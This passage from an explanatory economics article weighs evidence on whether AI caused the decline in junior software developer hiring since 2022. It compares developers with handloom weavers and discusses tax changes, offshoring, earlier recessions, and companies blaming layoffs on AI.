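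That timing resembles the cotton trade, where weavers' pay began to fall before there were many power looms. Attributing the whole drop in junior hiring since 2022 to AI is the same mistake as attributing the whole fall in weavers' pay since 1806 to the power loom. SignalFire's figures need even more caution because they start in 2019.

One explanation specific to the United States is a change in tax rules. From 2022, companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it at once. A company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay could deduct only $100,000 of that pay in the first year, so it owed tax on a $900,000 profit that it hadn't made. Crane and Soto expect their industry adjustment to account for tax changes, because they assume that such shocks shrink an industry without changing its mix of workers. But this rule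 made developers in particular more expensive, so the adjustment probably misses part of its effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The tax rule can't explain much of the gap in customer service. But this check can't show how much the rule affected programmers, because it leaves them out. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. If the rule had been the main cause, hiring of young developers should have started to recover after that.

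The effects of offshoring are harder to separate from those of AI. If a bank moves fifty programming jobs to India and keeps its American branch staff, coders become a smaller share of its American workforce. Crane and Soto's method would count that as a shock specific to coders, as it would if an AI agent had taken over the work. The Stanford team's control for remote work helps a little, since a job that someone can do from home is usually easier to move abroad.

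There were also a great many computing graduates, because students had enrolled in large numbers during the boom. This helps explain why so many of them are unemployed, but not why fewer young people have software jobs, since a larger supply of applicants should make hiring cheaper and, if anything, increase it.

Earlier slumps pose the most serious challenge to the AI explanation. Meng and Chen used official records from 21 states to compare young and older workers in industries exposed to AI and in other industries. They applied the same classification to the periods after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

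| | 2001 episode | 2008–09 episode | Since 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fall for young workers in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| Older workers in exposed industries | Fell | Fell | Rose about 2%, or possibly didn't change |

When employers cut back for any reason, they seem to stop hiring beginners first, so the larger fall in beginners' jobs is, by itself, weak evidence that AI is responsible. This time, however, older workers' jobs held up. The fall in beginners' jobs, after subtracting the changes among older workers and in other industries, was also larger than in most periods without a downturn. That fits a technology that does beginners' work better than experts' work, but it would also fit a long hiring freeze at companies that were doing well enough to keep their existing staff.

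Meng and Chen also checked the household survey up to September 2026. They found a relative fall of about 12%, but it shrank to about 2% when they grouped the data differently, which could easily be chance. Their results cover all exposed work, so the effect on programmers could be larger.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers since about 2024, adding to a decline that began for other reasons. None of these studies gives a reliable figure for AI's share of the decline.

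### Companies that blame AI for their layoffs

In February 2026, Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder Jack Dorsey said AI allowed smaller teams. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist there said she had seen very limited productivity gains from AI, and quit after refusing a 75% raise to stay.

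Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive cited AI, saying it generated 65% of the company's new code. But an investor had been demanding cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since 2017. The layoffs also included 150 people in various jobs in the augmented reality division. If AI had been the reason, one would expect the cuts to fall on programmers across the whole company. Intuit, an accounting software company, cut 3,000 jobs in May. Journalists linked the cuts to its new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

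Narayanan and Kapoor say that every story they examined about AI-driven layoffs of software engineers involved "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. They cite surveys suggesting that the practice is common. In one, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is received better than financial trouble.

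In a survey of over 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use. In anticipation of AI, 21% had made large cuts and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories. That is fair as a judgement of the technology, but employees still lose their jobs when executives act on a mistaken belief about AI. The belief may also turn out to be right as the tools improve.

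New York requires companies planning large layoffs to notify the state, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if automation is a reason. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, the coffee company Nespresso. Its notice covered 46 of the about 25,000 people laid off in the state over the period.

If a company tells investors that AI is transforming its workforce but leaves the AI box empty on a government layoff form, at least one of the two statements is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report. The form also covers only mass layoffs, which is a bigger limitation. A company that reduces its staff by not hiring beginners never has to file one, even if AI is the whole reason. The notices are good evidence against stories of mass dismissals caused by AI, but they are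 almost no evidence about the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept two kinds of job loss as real effects of AI. Chegg, which helps students with homework, and Stack Overflow laid people off because customers could ask a chatbot instead. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, have moved jobs from older products to AI ones. An agent did not take over a programmer's work in either case.

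### Weavers and developers side by side

| | Handloom weavers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fell 59% from 1806 to 1820 | Roughly steady since 2021, and rising for seniors |
| Number in the trade | Rose 30% from 1806 to 1820 | Coders still growing, by about 1% a year |
| Newcomers | Kept arriving | Employers hire fewer of them |
| Spread of the new tool | Power looms wove 5% of cotton cloth in 1815 and 95% by about 1845 | 44% of developers used AI in 2023 and 83% in 2026 |

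So far, experienced developers have kept their pay while newcomers struggle to get in. Nearly the opposite happened in weaving, which stayed open to newcomers, whose competition helped push down everyone's pay. Software is closer to English bootmaking, where the old trade shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it. But young men could take new jobs in boot factories, while it isn't clear yet what computing graduates will do instead.

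Total demand for cotton cloth rose enormously as it got cheaper. Demand for software has probably risen too, but the employment figures can't show by how much. Coder employment is growing slowly, which could mean that demand is rising slightly faster than productivity, or that neither has changed much, for example because companies have bought AI tools without changing how they work.

AI has spread much faster than either the power loom or the graphical interface did, so it is more reassuring that pay has not collapsed than it would have been four years after the first power looms. But the first AI tools to spread were mostly autocomplete and chat. Agents, which could do most of a programmer's daily work, came later, and because the latest payroll data end in June 2026, economists have little more than a year of evidence about them.

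As with the weavers, a count of developers could miss a collapse in pay. The best early sign would be a fall in the pay of developers with a given amount of experience, adjusted for inflation and including bonuses and shares. Even that may come late, because employers rarely cut salaries, whereas merchants could cut weavers' piece rates from one week to the next. Freelance rates and the offers that experienced developers receive when they change jobs would probably fall first. The available figures show senior pay rising, but they don't cover all of these measures.

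The age at which employment stops falling is also worth watching. The dashboard already shows faint signs of the young workers' pattern among people up to 34. Part of this is probably because the affected workers are getting older. Someone who wasn't hired at 24 in 2023 is 27 in 2026 and may still not be working as a developer, so the gap should move up by about a year of age every year. If it moves faster, companies have started to do without experienced developers.
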